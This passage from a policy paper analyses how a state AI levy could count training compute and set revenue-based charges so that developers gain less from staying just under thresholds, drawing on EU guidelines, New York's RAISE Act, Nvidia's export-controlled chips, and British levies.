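The table applies the three approaches to an invented project, with compute in units of 10^25 operations. It assumes that the Forum's count leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data, because generating data is not training, and that the EU would treat discarded branches as experiments.

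| Activity | Operations | Forum | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, without recomputation | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Discarded training branches | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tests for national-security risks | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12.2** | **7.0** | **9.0** | **12.0** |

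If the threshold were 10^26 operations, this developer would owe a levy only under the broadest count. New York's clause covers the original training run and later modifications but does not mention synthetic data, recomputation or discarded branches, so a developer there could argue for any of the three totals.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. The Forum's members would be subject to the rules, while one of the paper's three authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. For a levy, the case for the broad count is fairly strong, because it leaves developers fewer uncounted categories to move work into. But it still requires judgement. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area when a developer later uses the results in a particular model. A company with one research cluster and four models in progress could assign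 the same experiment to any of them, and would naturally choose the one furthest below the threshold.

### Partners and published models

Casper and colleagues close the A and B route by treating several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. If A and B have a contract to build the model together, their compute is added up, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The rule applies to joint ventures between rivals as well as to companies in the same group, so it covers some arrangements that an affiliate rule misses. But sister companies may not need a contract, since their parent can tell them what to do, so a law should cover companies under common control as well as those with an agreement.

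A developer could also divide a training run by publishing the model halfway through. Under the same proposal, developers can generally leave out the compute behind open models that they get free from others, because it would be hard to trace and anyone can start from those models. Developer A could therefore train a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, publish it, download it again and count only the 5 × 10^25 operations it adds afterwards. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators include the compute behind a model that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began.

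It isn't clear why the rule needs a time limit. Tracing the compute behind another developer's model can be impossible, but A has records for its own models, however old they are. The EU guidelines have no such limit, and include the compute behind existing weights no matter when the provider trained them. A time limit would also give developers a new date to plan around, and they could dispute when a project "began".

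### Small additions

Counting every later modification could mean monitoring thousands of minor ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed counting fine-tuning towards the threshold only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute, either at once or in total. They were writing about Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so their proposal never became a rule.

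They chose 15% as roughly the smallest addition whose effect on a model is detectable. Using data that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, they put the random variation in a model's loss at about 1%. Loss therefore has to fall by about 2% before one can be 95% confident that the model has improved. In the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), so a 2% fall requires multiplying the compute by

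0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, the value used earlier to illustrate the effect of trimming a run, the same 2% fall would need about 50% more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that some kinds of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's performance on particular tasks with less than 1% of the original compute. The 15% figure is a workable cut-off, but it does not mark the point at which a model becomes more dangerous.

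The rule would weaken New York's law if it applied when the same developer trains and fine-tunes a model. A developer could train a base model with just under 10^26 operations, then use another 14% to fine-tune it. The total would be nearly 1.14 × 10^26, but none of the fine-tuning would count. New York already counts all later training by the same developer, and that developer has the records to report it.

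The rule is more useful when the companies are unrelated. It would count C's addition of 22%, which the gap in the EU's rules leaves uncounted. It would also exempt the student and the makers of most of the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models that Pistillo and Villalobos found on one website.

They also describe California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, but apparently only for models that had already passed 10^26. The table compares the approaches, using a threshold of 10^26 for all of them.

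| Approach | A uses 7 × 10^25, affiliate B adds 5 × 10^25 by agreement | A publishes a 9 × 10^25 model, unrelated C adds 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Probably covered, as a group acting in concert | Probably not covered |
| EU method | Covered | Not covered, because C adds less than a third |
| Casper and colleagues | Covered, if the agreement is a formal partnership | Not covered, because C got the model free |
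| Pistillo and Villalobos | Covered, because B adds 71% | Covered, because C adds 22% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |

### Exempting safety work

A developer just below the threshold might skip some safety work if its compute would push the total over 10^26. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of the count any compute used only to reduce risks to society, as long as the work doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child abuse images from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national-security risks.

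This exemption is the weakest of their proposals for a levy. Suppose a project has used 1.04 × 10^26 operations, including 5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning that taught the model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. If the developer writes a memo classifying all of that fine-tuning as safety work, its total falls to 9.9 × 10^25, and it saves $3.5 million a year without changing the model.

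Firms have relabelled spending in this way to qualify for a tax cut. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) found that when a tax cut was offered to companies whose reported research spending passed a threshold, some reached it partly by relabelling other expenses as research. A hypothetical company that needed to spend 3 million yuan on research but had spent only 2.5 million could relabel 500,000 yuan of administrative expenses.

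An AI developer would use the same method as the Chinese companies, but to move compute out of a category rather than spending into one. The study shows that firms respond to a notch by changing labels when the label determines what they owe, though it does not measure how many AI developers would do so. Compute may be even harder to check than spending, because a computer's logs can show that a training run took place and how long it lasted, but not whether its purpose was safety.

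Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would require an auditable justification for each exemption. That would probably stop the crudest claims, but it would not settle honest disagreements about training that makes a model both safer and more useful, as a lot of fine-tuning does.

The European Commission uses a rule that is easier to check. It counts all compute that directly changes the model's weights, whatever its purpose, but not purely diagnostic work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It would therefore count training a model to refuse requests, but not testing whether the model refuses them.

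This should do little to discourage safety training, because Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. A developer that needs to save that much compute can take it out of pre-training instead. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, using 1% less compute raises a model's loss by only about 0.05%. However, the 1% figure comes from research published in 2023, and developers now put much more compute into the later stages of training. If legislators still want to exempt safety training, they could cap the exemption at 1% of the project's total compute, which would also limit what a developer could gain by relabelling other training as safety training.

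### A counting rule for a levy

The best parts of these schemes can be combined fairly easily. A levy should count all the compute used to produce a model's weights, including the compute used to produce any earlier model it was built from. A developer's total should include what it used itself, what its affiliates used on the same model or its predecessors, and what anyone else used under an agreement with it. The combined compute of A and B would then exceed the threshold, with or without a contract between them and whether or not A had published its model in between. So would the combined compute of two affiliates that merged their models.

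The rule also has to specify who pays, so that A and B do not each owe a share for the same model. The state could bill whichever company finished the model and hold the others jointly responsible, as the FDA does with drug companies.

For an unrelated company, a percentage limit is still necessary, but a levy can set it lower than the EU's one-third. The EU has to protect small businesses that modify large models because its provider duties have no revenue test. New York's levy applies only above $500 million of revenue, so start-ups would not pay it even if the limit were 15%. A 15% limit would leave a gap only for original models between about 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, compared with 7.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 under the one-third rule. The lower limit should apply only to the levy and the duties of large developers, since New York also has duties for frontier developers of any size.

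A company that buys or licenses a model can ask for the compute figure in the contract. A company that downloads a model may have to estimate the figure, and the law should specify what happens if it can't. The EU sets a much lower limit for models whose compute is unknown, which makes sense for documentation duties. Under a levy, though, that limit could make a large company pay when it had only fine-tuned a small open model. It would be fairer to let the company use an estimate published by the regulator.

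Even an accurate total of training compute can understate what a model can do, because a developer can also improve the model by training it on a stronger model's answers or by giving it more compute when it runs.

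## Handling development staged to stay below a threshold

A levy based on training compute alone would miss those improvements. A designer might therefore charge a developer when a model becomes more capable or when the developer releases it. But the developer could then release one large improvement in several small steps, or use a model internally and never release it. Under a compute threshold, it could stop a training run just below the threshold and finish it later. Developers also do all of these things for ordinary reasons, so a rule has to work without proof of motive.

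### Stopping a run just short of the threshold

Suppose a developer wants a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It stops training at 9.9 × 10^25, releases the model, and finishes the training some months later. The developer only postpones the last operations, rather than giving them up for good as in the earlier example of trimming a run. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the model's loss is about 1% higher until training is finished.

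The developer can make up for some of this by improving the model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Some of them, such as better prompts, need hardly any training compute, though competitors with larger models can use them too.

If the state bills by calendar year, crossing the threshold in January instead of December could save a whole year's charge, much as moving a contract into January can under a revenue test. Pausing a run already under way is an expensive way to delay the crossing. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each (an assumed price), leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, more than the $3.5 million a year assumed earlier for the levy and duties. Giving the chips other work in December and starting the run a few weeks later would cost much less.

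A developer might also stop at 9.9 × 10^25 because it has spent its budget, promised customers a launch date, or needs the chips for another project. The run's settings give some evidence of what it planned. Many developers reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, on a schedule that ends at the planned end of the run. A schedule that runs to 1.2 × 10^26 shows that the developer originally meant to go further, but not why it stopped. Some developers keep the rate steady until they decide to finish, so their settings don't show a planned end.

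### Dividing one gain among several releases

Suppose a developer must pay a charge when its model gains at least five points on a capability index, a single score that combines the results of many tests. A levy meant to follow risk more closely than New York's does might work this way. The developer's last assessed model scored 100, and its next three releases each score three points higher than the one before.

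| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 103 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 106 | 3 | 6, so the charge falls due |
| Third | 109 | 3 | 3, because the second release is now the last assessed model |

If the law compares each model with the previous release, the developer can keep adding three points at a time and never pay the levy. If the law instead compares each model with the last one assessed, the gains add up and the second release triggers the levy.

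Some release schedules still reduce what a developer pays under the better comparison. A developer that advances 4.9 points per release pays at every second release, or once for every 9.8 points. A developer that saves up 20 points for one release pays only once. To remove both advantages, the law could charge for each full five points and carry the remainder forward. The second release in the example would then move the baseline to 105 instead of 106, and a single jump of 20 points would incur four charges. The total would depend on how far the developer's models had advanced, not on the number of releases.

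How much the developer loses by staging depends on when the improvements are ready. If it had all nine points at the start and releases them three at a time, three months apart, customers wait six months for the last three, and some may go to a competitor. If the improvements become ready gradually, the developer loses nothing by releasing them gradually. Frequent small updates are normal in software, and a developer that prefers them for engineering reasons would follow the same schedule as one avoiding the charge.

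New York already ties a reporting requirement, though not a payment, to model releases. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a transparency report is due for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each large developer must describe in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. The Act does not specify whether to compare a model with the previous release or with the last one that had a report, so a developer could choose a test that ten small releases in a row would never meet. For a levy, the state would have to set both the size of change that triggers payment and the baseline for measuring it.

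Any capability trigger also depends on tests that bring out what a model can do, and weak testing would delay the charge.

### When developers reassess their own models

AI developers have had to solve a similar problem in their voluntary safety frameworks, which set out when they will retest models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment if effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

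Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as extra operations. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, effective compute has grown fourfold, even if the developer used no more operations. Anthropic described how to measure it as an open research question.

Suppose three successive models each increase effective compute 1.9-fold. None reaches the fourfold trigger when compared with its predecessor. But their effective compute is 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9 times that of the last assessed model, so the third needs a full assessment. The six-month rule might require an assessment of the second model first, because it applies however small each increase is.

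Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

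Even the six-month rule caused an argument about what it meant. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. The critic wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. A reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, said the policy already contained that commitment. If a payment had depended on who was right, the two sides might have needed a court to decide.

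Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, do not include the fourfold trigger. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

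Small steps can still add up under the new policy, because it compares a model with those already analysed, not just with the previous release. But the policy sets no number for "significantly", and Anthropic decides when a model meets the test. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reviewed the February version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. That is a bigger problem for a levy, because the company making the judgement would also be the one paying.

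A levy should not copy the new baseline either. Under Anthropic's policy, an analysis in any public document counts, including a system card (a description the developer publishes with a new model). A developer could therefore publish a short analysis with every small release, so that each model is compared only with its predecessor. This does no harm when the purpose is to have the risks analysed, but a levy's baseline should move only when the developer pays.

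### Keeping a model in internal use

If a charge falls due on release, a developer can avoid it by never releasing the model. The developer would lose all sales, so this makes no sense for a model that would earn $20 million a year in profit when the charge is $2 million. The developer loses much less if the model is mainly useful inside the company, for example to write code or produce training data.

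A developer might train a large model, train a smaller one on its answers, and sell only the smaller one. This makes engineering sense because small models cost less to run. A developer may also keep a finished model internal for months to test its safety. A levy that treated every delay as avoidance would penalize developers for being careful.

A release-based charge would depend heavily on definitions. In the New York State Senate's text of the Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The Act does not define "third party", so a developer in a large corporate group might argue that employees of its sister companies are not third parties. A developer could also describe a year-long trial with selected customers as an evaluation.

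New York's levy mostly avoids these problems. It also covers developing or operating a frontier model, so a model in internal use counts. But the Act applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer could train its only model above 10^26 operations in Texas, use it only in California, and sell New Yorkers smaller models trained on its answers. It would probably owe nothing, because New York's compute clause does not mention synthetic data. Training the large model would cost tens of millions of dollars, so nobody would do this just to avoid the levy, but a developer that already worked this way would still avoid it.

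Under its current policy, Anthropic also publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models it has already analysed. The 30 days begin when the company reaches that conclusion, not when employees start using the model. A levy instead needs a date that records can establish, such as the first day anyone outside the team building the model used it for ordinary work.

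### Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

The closest documented case of a company designing to a technical threshold is Nvidia's response to export controls. Nvidia had to change its products to get below the threshold, whereas a bank can get below an asset threshold by selling loans.

In October 2022, the United States began to require a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had both a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for moving data to and from other chips and a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP was 312 × 16 = 4,992.

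The table gives widely reported specifications, some of them rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Below the 2022 link limit |
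| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 limits |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with the full processing speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips. The slower links meant they didn't need a licence, because a chip needed one only if it reached the limits on both processing speed and link speed. AI developers could likewise avoid meeting New York's two tests by staying below just one of the thresholds.

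The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these limits with simpler ones. It dropped the link speed limit and covered any chip designed or marketed for data centres with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also covered some slower chips, depending on their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres). A briefing by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), reported that the agency presented the changes as closing loopholes. The revision took effect on 17 November 2023, 13 months after the first limits.

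Nvidia then designed the H20. One of the new limits for slower chips began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP was 2,368, which is 1.3% lower. Another limit began at a TPP of 1,600 but applied only to chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20's area was about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Nvidia also restored the fast links, which the rule no longer limited, and gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100. Memory bandwidth matters a lot when a model is answering users, so the H20 was more useful for that work than its TPP suggests.

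The United States also restricted the H20 in 2025, then allowed some shipments from August, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), a Romanian news report that cites Nvidia. Since January 2026, the agency has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions and has more than six times the H20's TPP.

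It is harder to design a chip to fit just below the new limits. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a new chip designed around the limits would not. The exporter has to explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, and an independent laboratory tests samples before export. Shipments to China also cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.

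The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping even the older chips it had licences to sell.

Nvidia had far more money at stake than a developer would under any likely levy. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Even if it earned only 10 cents of profit per dollar of sales, it would have made $240 million in three months, nearly 70 times the $3.5 million a year assumed for New York's levy and duties. Nvidia could also lose the whole sale if a chip exceeded the limits, whereas a developer above a levy threshold can pay the levy and continue.

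The case therefore shows how precisely a company can design to a published number when billions of dollars depend on it, but not that an AI developer would redesign a product to save a few million. However, shortening a training run takes much less work than designing a chip, so a much smaller saving could be enough to motivate it.

### Testing the remedies

A cumulative count covers a developer that stops training below the threshold and later resumes. New York already counts later training, so the developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold soon after it resumes. Covering continued training by an affiliate requires the separate aggregation rule proposed earlier.

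Heim and Koessler would count only the main pre-training run. They argue that research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little, and that regulators could not keep remeasuring models that other companies modify. These are reasonable arguments for a rule that identifies risky models. Under a levy, though, a developer could stop pre-training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and call the remaining training something else.

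The newest chip rule also uses a cumulative count. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s). The count includes "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by spreading one system over several buildings. It is less clear whether a customer could stay below it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. A cumulative count for AI models also needs a good definition of what to count together.

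Charging at the start of training would cover models used only internally, because the developer would owe the money before it decided whether to release anything. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report planned training as well as training in progress. Some runs fail, so a developer that paid $2 million for a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and abandoned it at 3 × 10^25 should get its money back. If a developer plans a short run and later extends it, the charge could fall due as soon as it decides to pass the threshold, so understating the plan would delay payment only briefly.

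The words "initiated" and "intends to use" in New York's definition of a frontier developer already work partly this way. They cover a developer from the start of a run planned for 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and they still cover the developer if it pauses at 9.9 × 10^25 but intends to finish.

The wording works less well for conditional plans. A developer might train to 9.9 × 10^25, study the results, and decide in March whether to continue. This is sensible engineering and may not amount to an intention to pass the threshold. The uncertainty affects only timing, because a developer that does continue past 10^26 "has used" the compute, whatever it intended. A developer that drops its plan for good is also hard to classify, since it once intended to pass 10^26 but no longer does.

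A look-back period could add together the capability gains of the past 12 months. This would catch three-point releases six months apart, but a developer that released one every 13 months would never reach the five-point threshold. Measuring gains from a baseline that stays in place until the developer pays would close this gap.

Look-back periods are more useful for removing the benefit of delay. Suppose a developer pauses a run just short of the threshold in November 2027, resumes it, and crosses the threshold in February 2028. If the law treated any run resumed within 12 months as continuous, the state could bill the developer for 2027 as well. The state would not need to prove why the developer paused, but a developer with an innocent reason could owe an extra year's charge. The state could not backdate the duties, because a developer cannot follow a safety framework retrospectively.

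| Remedy | Stopping short, then resuming | Several small releases | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count | Works once the total passes the threshold | Works if the baseline moves only on payment | Does not help if the charge falls due on release |
| Charge at the start of training | Works if the plan covers the whole run | Misses gains that need no new run | Works |
| 12-month look-back | Removes most of the benefit of delay | Fails if the releases are far enough apart | Does not help |
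| "Initiated" and "intends to use" | Works for firm plans, less clearly for conditional ones | Does not help | Works for models developed or operated in New York |

For a levy based on compute, the best combination is a cumulative count, a refundable charge at the start of training, and a look-back for resumed runs. A capability index would follow risk more closely, but the state would have to maintain the tests and defend every score near a threshold, which is a lot of work for a charge of a few million dollars.

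None of these remedies affects a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and never resumes. Its model is below the threshold, and the developer will have a reason to stop there as long as crossing it costs a large fixed sum.

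## Choosing a charge schedule that rewards avoidance less

Closing the routes developers use to get under a threshold makes avoidance more expensive. Changing how the charge rises with size can also make avoidance less profitable. If a flat levy of $2 million applies above $500 million of revenue, a developer just over that threshold can save the whole $2 million by reducing its revenue slightly. Other schedules can raise similar sums while rewarding avoidance much less.

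### Four schedules for one levy

The table applies four schedules to five invented developers (all figures in millions of dollars). The stepped charge rises by $0.5 million each time revenue reaches $500 million, $525 million, $550 million and $575 million. The taper rises steadily from zero at $500 million of revenue to $2 million at $600 million, then stays there. The proportional charge is 0.042% of a developer's total revenue if that revenue is above $500 million. As in the earlier calculations, each further dollar of revenue earns 50 cents of profit, and no other duties begin at the threshold.

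| Revenue before any avoidance | Flat charge | Four steps | Taper | 0.042% of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 502 | 0 (shrinks to 500) | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 530 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 580 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8.4 |
| **Total raised** | **8** | **7.5** | **6.2** | **9.9** |
| **Dominated range** | 4 | Four ranges of 1 | None | 0.42 |

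The steps reduce the reward for avoidance but don't remove it. Their four dominated ranges are $4 million wide in total, so a developer is about as likely to land in one of them as in the single range under the flat charge. But it can save at most $0.5 million by shrinking, which may not be worth the trouble. More steps would reduce the saving further. A hundred steps of $20,000 would leave ranges only $40,000 wide each, but a taper would be simpler than that many steps.

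Under the taper, each dollar of sales between $500 million and $600 million adds 2 cents to the levy, so a developer that makes 50 cents of profit on that dollar keeps 48. It would turn away only sales that earn less than 2 cents on the dollar. Moving sales to another company on paper would also no longer be profitable. In the earlier example, this cost 2 cents per dollar plus $1 million to set up, and under the taper it saves at most 2 cents per dollar. The evidence from Pakistan also supports a taper, since Kleven and Waseem found no significant bunching once kinks had replaced the notches.

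The taper has to be wider than F/m, the width of the dominated range that it replaces. If the charge rose from zero to $2 million over only $4 million of revenue, each further dollar of revenue would add 50 cents to the charge and leave the developer with no extra profit.

The taper raises less from these five developers than the flat charge does, because those just above the threshold pay less. Setting the full charge at about $2.6 million would bring the total back to $8 million, with a rate of 2.6 cents per dollar within the taper.

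The proportional charge still has a notch, because a developer whose revenue crosses $500 million owes $210,000 at once. The state could remove it by charging 0.047% on only the revenue above $500 million. That would also raise $9.9 million from these five developers, and the one with $502 million would owe about $940.

Both proportional versions put most of the bill on one company. The developer with $20 billion of revenue pays about 85% of the total under the 0.042% charge, compared with 25% under the flat charge. It could object that overseeing it does not cost 40 times as much as overseeing a developer with $500 million of revenue. But it can easily afford $8.4 million, which is 0.042% of its revenue, while the flat charge of $2 million is almost 0.4% of the revenue of a developer just above the threshold.

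The flat charge is the easiest to administer, since the state needs to know only whether a developer is above the threshold. The state needs a rough revenue figure for steps and an exact one for the taper, but only for developers below $600 million. A proportional charge requires an exact figure from every developer, but much less money depends on it. If the state and a developer near the threshold disagree about $1 million of revenue, the amount at stake can be $2 million under the flat charge, $20,000 under the taper and $470 under a 0.047% charge on revenue above the threshold.

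Fixed sums are also easier for a developer to budget for, unless the state has to recover a set total from developers, as New York does. In that case, under any schedule, each developer's bill depends on who else is paying.

### Fixed sums by band in Britain

Britain's Economic Crime Levy is an example of a stepped charge. It funds action against economic crime and is charged to businesses covered by money-laundering rules, such as banks and casinos. The government's policy paper *Economic Crime Levy* (2026) sets out the charges from April 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those charges, again assuming that half of each further pound of revenue is profit.

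| UK revenue | Annual charge | Jump on entering the band | Dominated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £10.2 million | Nothing | | |
| Above £10.2 million, up to £36 million | £10,200 | £10,200 | £20,400 |
| Above £36 million, up to £500 million | £36,000 | £25,800 | £51,600 |
| Above £500 million, up to £1 billion | £500,000 | £464,000 | £928,000 |
| Above £1 billion | £1 million | £500,000 | £1 million |

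The government aims for no business to pay more than 0.1% of its revenue. A firm just inside any of the four paying bands owes almost exactly 0.1%, and the share falls as the firm grows towards the next band. This limit also keeps the notches small, with no dominated range wider than 0.2% of the revenue at which it begins. Under the same limit, New York could charge at most $500,000 at the $500 million threshold instead of $2 million, which would cut the dominated range from $4 million to $1 million.

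Fixed sums are predictable only until the government changes them. According to *ECL25000*, a page of the internal manual of HMRC, the UK tax authority, the charge for the largest firms was £250,000 until March 2024 and then £500,000. It has since doubled again, to £1 million. The charge is cheap to administer, though. According to the policy paper, adapting computer systems to the new bands will cost up to £1.2 million, to collect at least £110 million a year in extra revenue.

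The levy appears to apply to each legal entity, not to a whole group. HMRC's *ECL24100* assigns a band according to a "person's" UK revenue, and *April 2026 increases to the Economic Crime Levy for professional firms*, by the accountants Moore Kingston Smith, refers to the revenue "of the entity". Neither mentions adding together the revenue of related companies. A group relying on this would need to check Part 3 of the Finance Act 2022, which contains the levy.

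If each entity pays separately, a company with £1.2 billion of UK revenue could split into three regulated companies with £400 million each. Together they would owe £108,000 instead of £1 million.

The choice of revenue measure gives some companies another reason to split up. Saffery's *Economic Crime Levy (ECL)*, another accountants' guide, explains that a firm must count all its UK revenue, including revenue from activities that the money-laundering rules do not cover. Suppose a company earns £1.1 billion in the UK, but only £30 million of it comes from a regulated business. The company owes £1 million. If it moved the regulated business into a subsidiary, the subsidiary would owe £10,200. The company would have to pay for the move and for a new registration with a supervisor, but those costs would mostly fall in the first year.

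Moore Kingston Smith notes that the levy's bands shrink for short accounting periods, so a company can't get into a lower band just by closing its books early.

Nobody can yet measure bunching at £500 million, because that threshold is new. Before April 2026, every firm between £36 million and £1 billion faced the same £36,000 charge. Payments under the new bands are due in September 2027. Even then, there may be too few firms to detect bunching. The government expects 100 to 110 firms to have revenue between £500 million and £1 billion. If their revenues were spread evenly, the chance of finding even one firm in the dominated range would be only about one in five.

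The official forecast seems to make no allowance for avoidance. Multiplying the midpoint of each official estimate of payer numbers by the increase in those payers' charge gives about £106 million a year, slightly less than the £110 million to £115 million that the government expects to gain. This forecast is not evidence that firms will not avoid the charge. The thresholds at £10.2 million and £36 million have been in place since 2022, so the tax authority and the two other collectors should hold the returns needed for a bunching study.

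### A percentage of revenue in online safety

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sent out its first bills for regulating online safety in October 2026. Social media, search and other services pay a percentage of their revenue to fund this work. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) sets the threshold for paying at £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue, which means revenue from the regulated parts of a provider's services anywhere in the world. Liz Kendall, then the minister responsible, accepted that figure in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), her letter to Ofcom.

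Each provider pays the same percentage, which Ofcom calculates by dividing its costs by the payers' combined revenue. In its 2024 consultation, *Online safety fees and penalties*, Ofcom expected a rate of about 0.02%. It has since set the rate for 2026/27 and publishes it in its tariff tables.

At 0.02%, a provider that reaches £250 million owes £50,000. With 50 pence of profit per pound, the dominated range is about £100,000 wide, or 0.04% of the threshold. Dividing the same bill equally among providers would have created a much larger notch. The consultation put the combined revenue of the providers it surveyed at £350 billion to £400 billion, so a 0.02% charge on the middle of that range would raise £75 million. Split equally among 40 providers, the charge would be almost £1.9 million each, and the dominated range would be about £3.8 million wide.

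The drawback of this small notch is the concentration described earlier. The five largest providers in the survey had about 90% of the revenue, so they would pay about 90% of the fees. The first invoices also arrived half-way through the charging year, which began in April 2026, because Ofcom had to check everyone's revenue before it could set the percentage. In later years, Ofcom plans to announce the percentage in March and start sending invoices in April.

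Most of the administrative work goes into deciding which revenue counts. Suppose a music service has £100 million in subscription revenue and also runs a regulated chat service. Listeners spend 20% of their time in the chat, but it brings in 5% of the advertising revenue. The consultation discusses a similar case, and under its proposals either measure would be a reasonable way to divide the subscription revenue. The provider could count £20 million or £5 million. At a rate of 0.02%, the choice changes its fee by £3,000. Under a flat charge, the same £15 million difference could determine whether a provider near the threshold owed anything.

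Ofcom had to send formal information requests to some of the providers that notified it for the first year. Some had not shown how they calculated their revenue, or had not explained which parts of a service they left out. Ofcom also reminded providers not to deduct costs they would normally report separately, and to justify leaving out any large source of revenue. A provider could lower its reported revenue at any of these points, but missing paperwork does not show that it was trying to avoid the fee.

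The number of notifications is slightly reassuring. In its consultation, the regulator expected more than 20 providers to pay, perhaps as many as 40, and over 40 came forward. But the first year could hardly show whether providers would sell less to stay under the £250 million threshold. It used 2024 revenue, and the regulator first proposed the threshold that autumn, so providers had at most a few months to respond.

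An AI levy would raise the same question about which revenue to count. New York's size test includes all of a group's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. If the state billed developers on that total, a company that makes most of its money from advertising or shopping could pay most of the cost of AI oversight. If it billed them only on AI revenue, someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising revenue depends on its language model. The British approach is workable here because the rate is low enough that a rough estimate would do little harm.

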